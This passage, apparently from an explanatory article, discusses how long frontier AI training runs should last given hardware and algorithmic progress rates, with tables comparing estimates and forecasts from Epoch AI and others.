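After a run, a developer can also use the chips it bought for experiments, training the next AI model or serving customers. The 2022 model counts their full price as a cost of one run, as if they became worthless at the deadline. Their later use makes it less wasteful to buy chips shortly before a deadline and train briefly.

If the developer already owns the chips and doesn't plan to replace them, it has no reason to wait for better hardware. The best length then depends only on how fast algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's 2025 rate of threefold a year, it is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. The developer would still have some reason to prefer a shorter run, which would free the chips for other work sooner.

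### Better algorithms partway through a run

The model assumes that a developer must start a new run to use a better algorithm. If developers could adopt every improvement during a run, they would have no reason to wait for better algorithms, and the best length would depend only on hardware. With chips improving 1.35x a year, the best length would be 3.3 years. If developers could adopt half the yearly improvement in algorithms during a run, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 14 months.

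Some changes are easy to make. Meta's team adjusted the mix of training text several times during the Llama run, for example by increasing the share of non-English text. Developers can also replace the software that runs calculations on the chips, or apply new post-training methods after pretraining.

Changes to the model's structure are harder. A new chip may work best with layers of a different size or with less precise numbers, and a partly trained model may not adapt well to either. Developers changed the structure of OpenAI Five partway through training, but Rerun, which they trained from scratch, worked better.

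Adopting a new method can also lengthen a run. The EleutherAI members quoted in the LessWrong essay said GPT-4 was delayed because OpenAI changed hardware partway through training. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Epoch AI's 8.6-month figure depends heavily on its estimate that algorithms improve 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a writer with no experience training language models, argues that the core methods have improved much more slowly. The author estimates a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text.

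One objection to higher estimates is that they can count the benefits of training larger models as algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with model size. If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models, Epoch AI's method would still record algorithmic progress in later years, even though the algorithm had not improved. Such gains give the developer no reason to delay a run, because it already has the algorithm.

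But the 30% figure leaves out some improvements, including better training data and methods for handling long documents. The essay compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. The author guesses that this 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper hardware (6x), better algorithms (5x), software better suited to the chips (2.5x) and better data (8x). Excluding the hardware gains, the improvement is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

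The table shows the best length at different rates of progress, with chips improving 1.35x a year.

| Basis for the estimate | Improvement a year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithms only, from the 2026 essay | 1.3x | 21 months |
| All non-hardware gains in the nanochat comparison | 1.9x | 12.5 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months | 2.8x | 9.0 months |
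| Epoch AI's 2025 update | 3x | 8.6 months |
| A guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 4x | 7.1 months |

The rate that matters for run length includes only improvements that a developer would miss by starting now. Software that makes the chips more efficient and better training data may not count, if the developer can add them later. The best length could therefore be well over nine months. But the 21-month figure depends on a rate of 1.3x, which is a non-specialist's rough estimate, so it is a weak basis for predicting that developers will train for that long.

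### Forecasts and the record so far

Epoch AI's 2025 update also estimated that if run lengths grew by 1.4x a year, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Other forecasts use different growth rates or starting points.

| Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 update | Trend of 1.4x a year | 8.6 months in May 2027 |
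| Sevilla's reply | Growth of about 1.3x a year from 90 days | 9 months by the end of the decade |
| Pilz and colleagues | Growth of 1.4x a year | 16 months in 2030 |
| *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* | Trend in each year's longest run | 6.6 months in 2030 |

Pilz and colleagues mention the 16-month forecast in a footnote as an extrapolation, and they point out that it exceeds the best length. The forecast implies a starting length of about 90 days in 2025, close to the recorded length of Grok 3's run. From the same starting point, growth of 1.4x a year would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028, almost a year later than Epoch AI's central date. Epoch AI's date implies that the trend had already reached about 120 days when xAI released Grok 3.

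The known runs are behind this schedule. To reach 8.6 months by May 2027, the largest runs would have had to last about seven months by late 2026. The longest 2025 run in Clancy and Naugle's data took about four and a half months. August 2025, the early end of Epoch AI's interval, also passed without a known nine-month frontier run, though the leading developers have published too little since then to rule one out.

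If the largest runs still took about 90 days at the end of 2026 and then started lengthening again by 1.4x a year, they would reach 8.6 months in early 2030, about 11 and a half months by the end of that year, and 16 months in late 2031.
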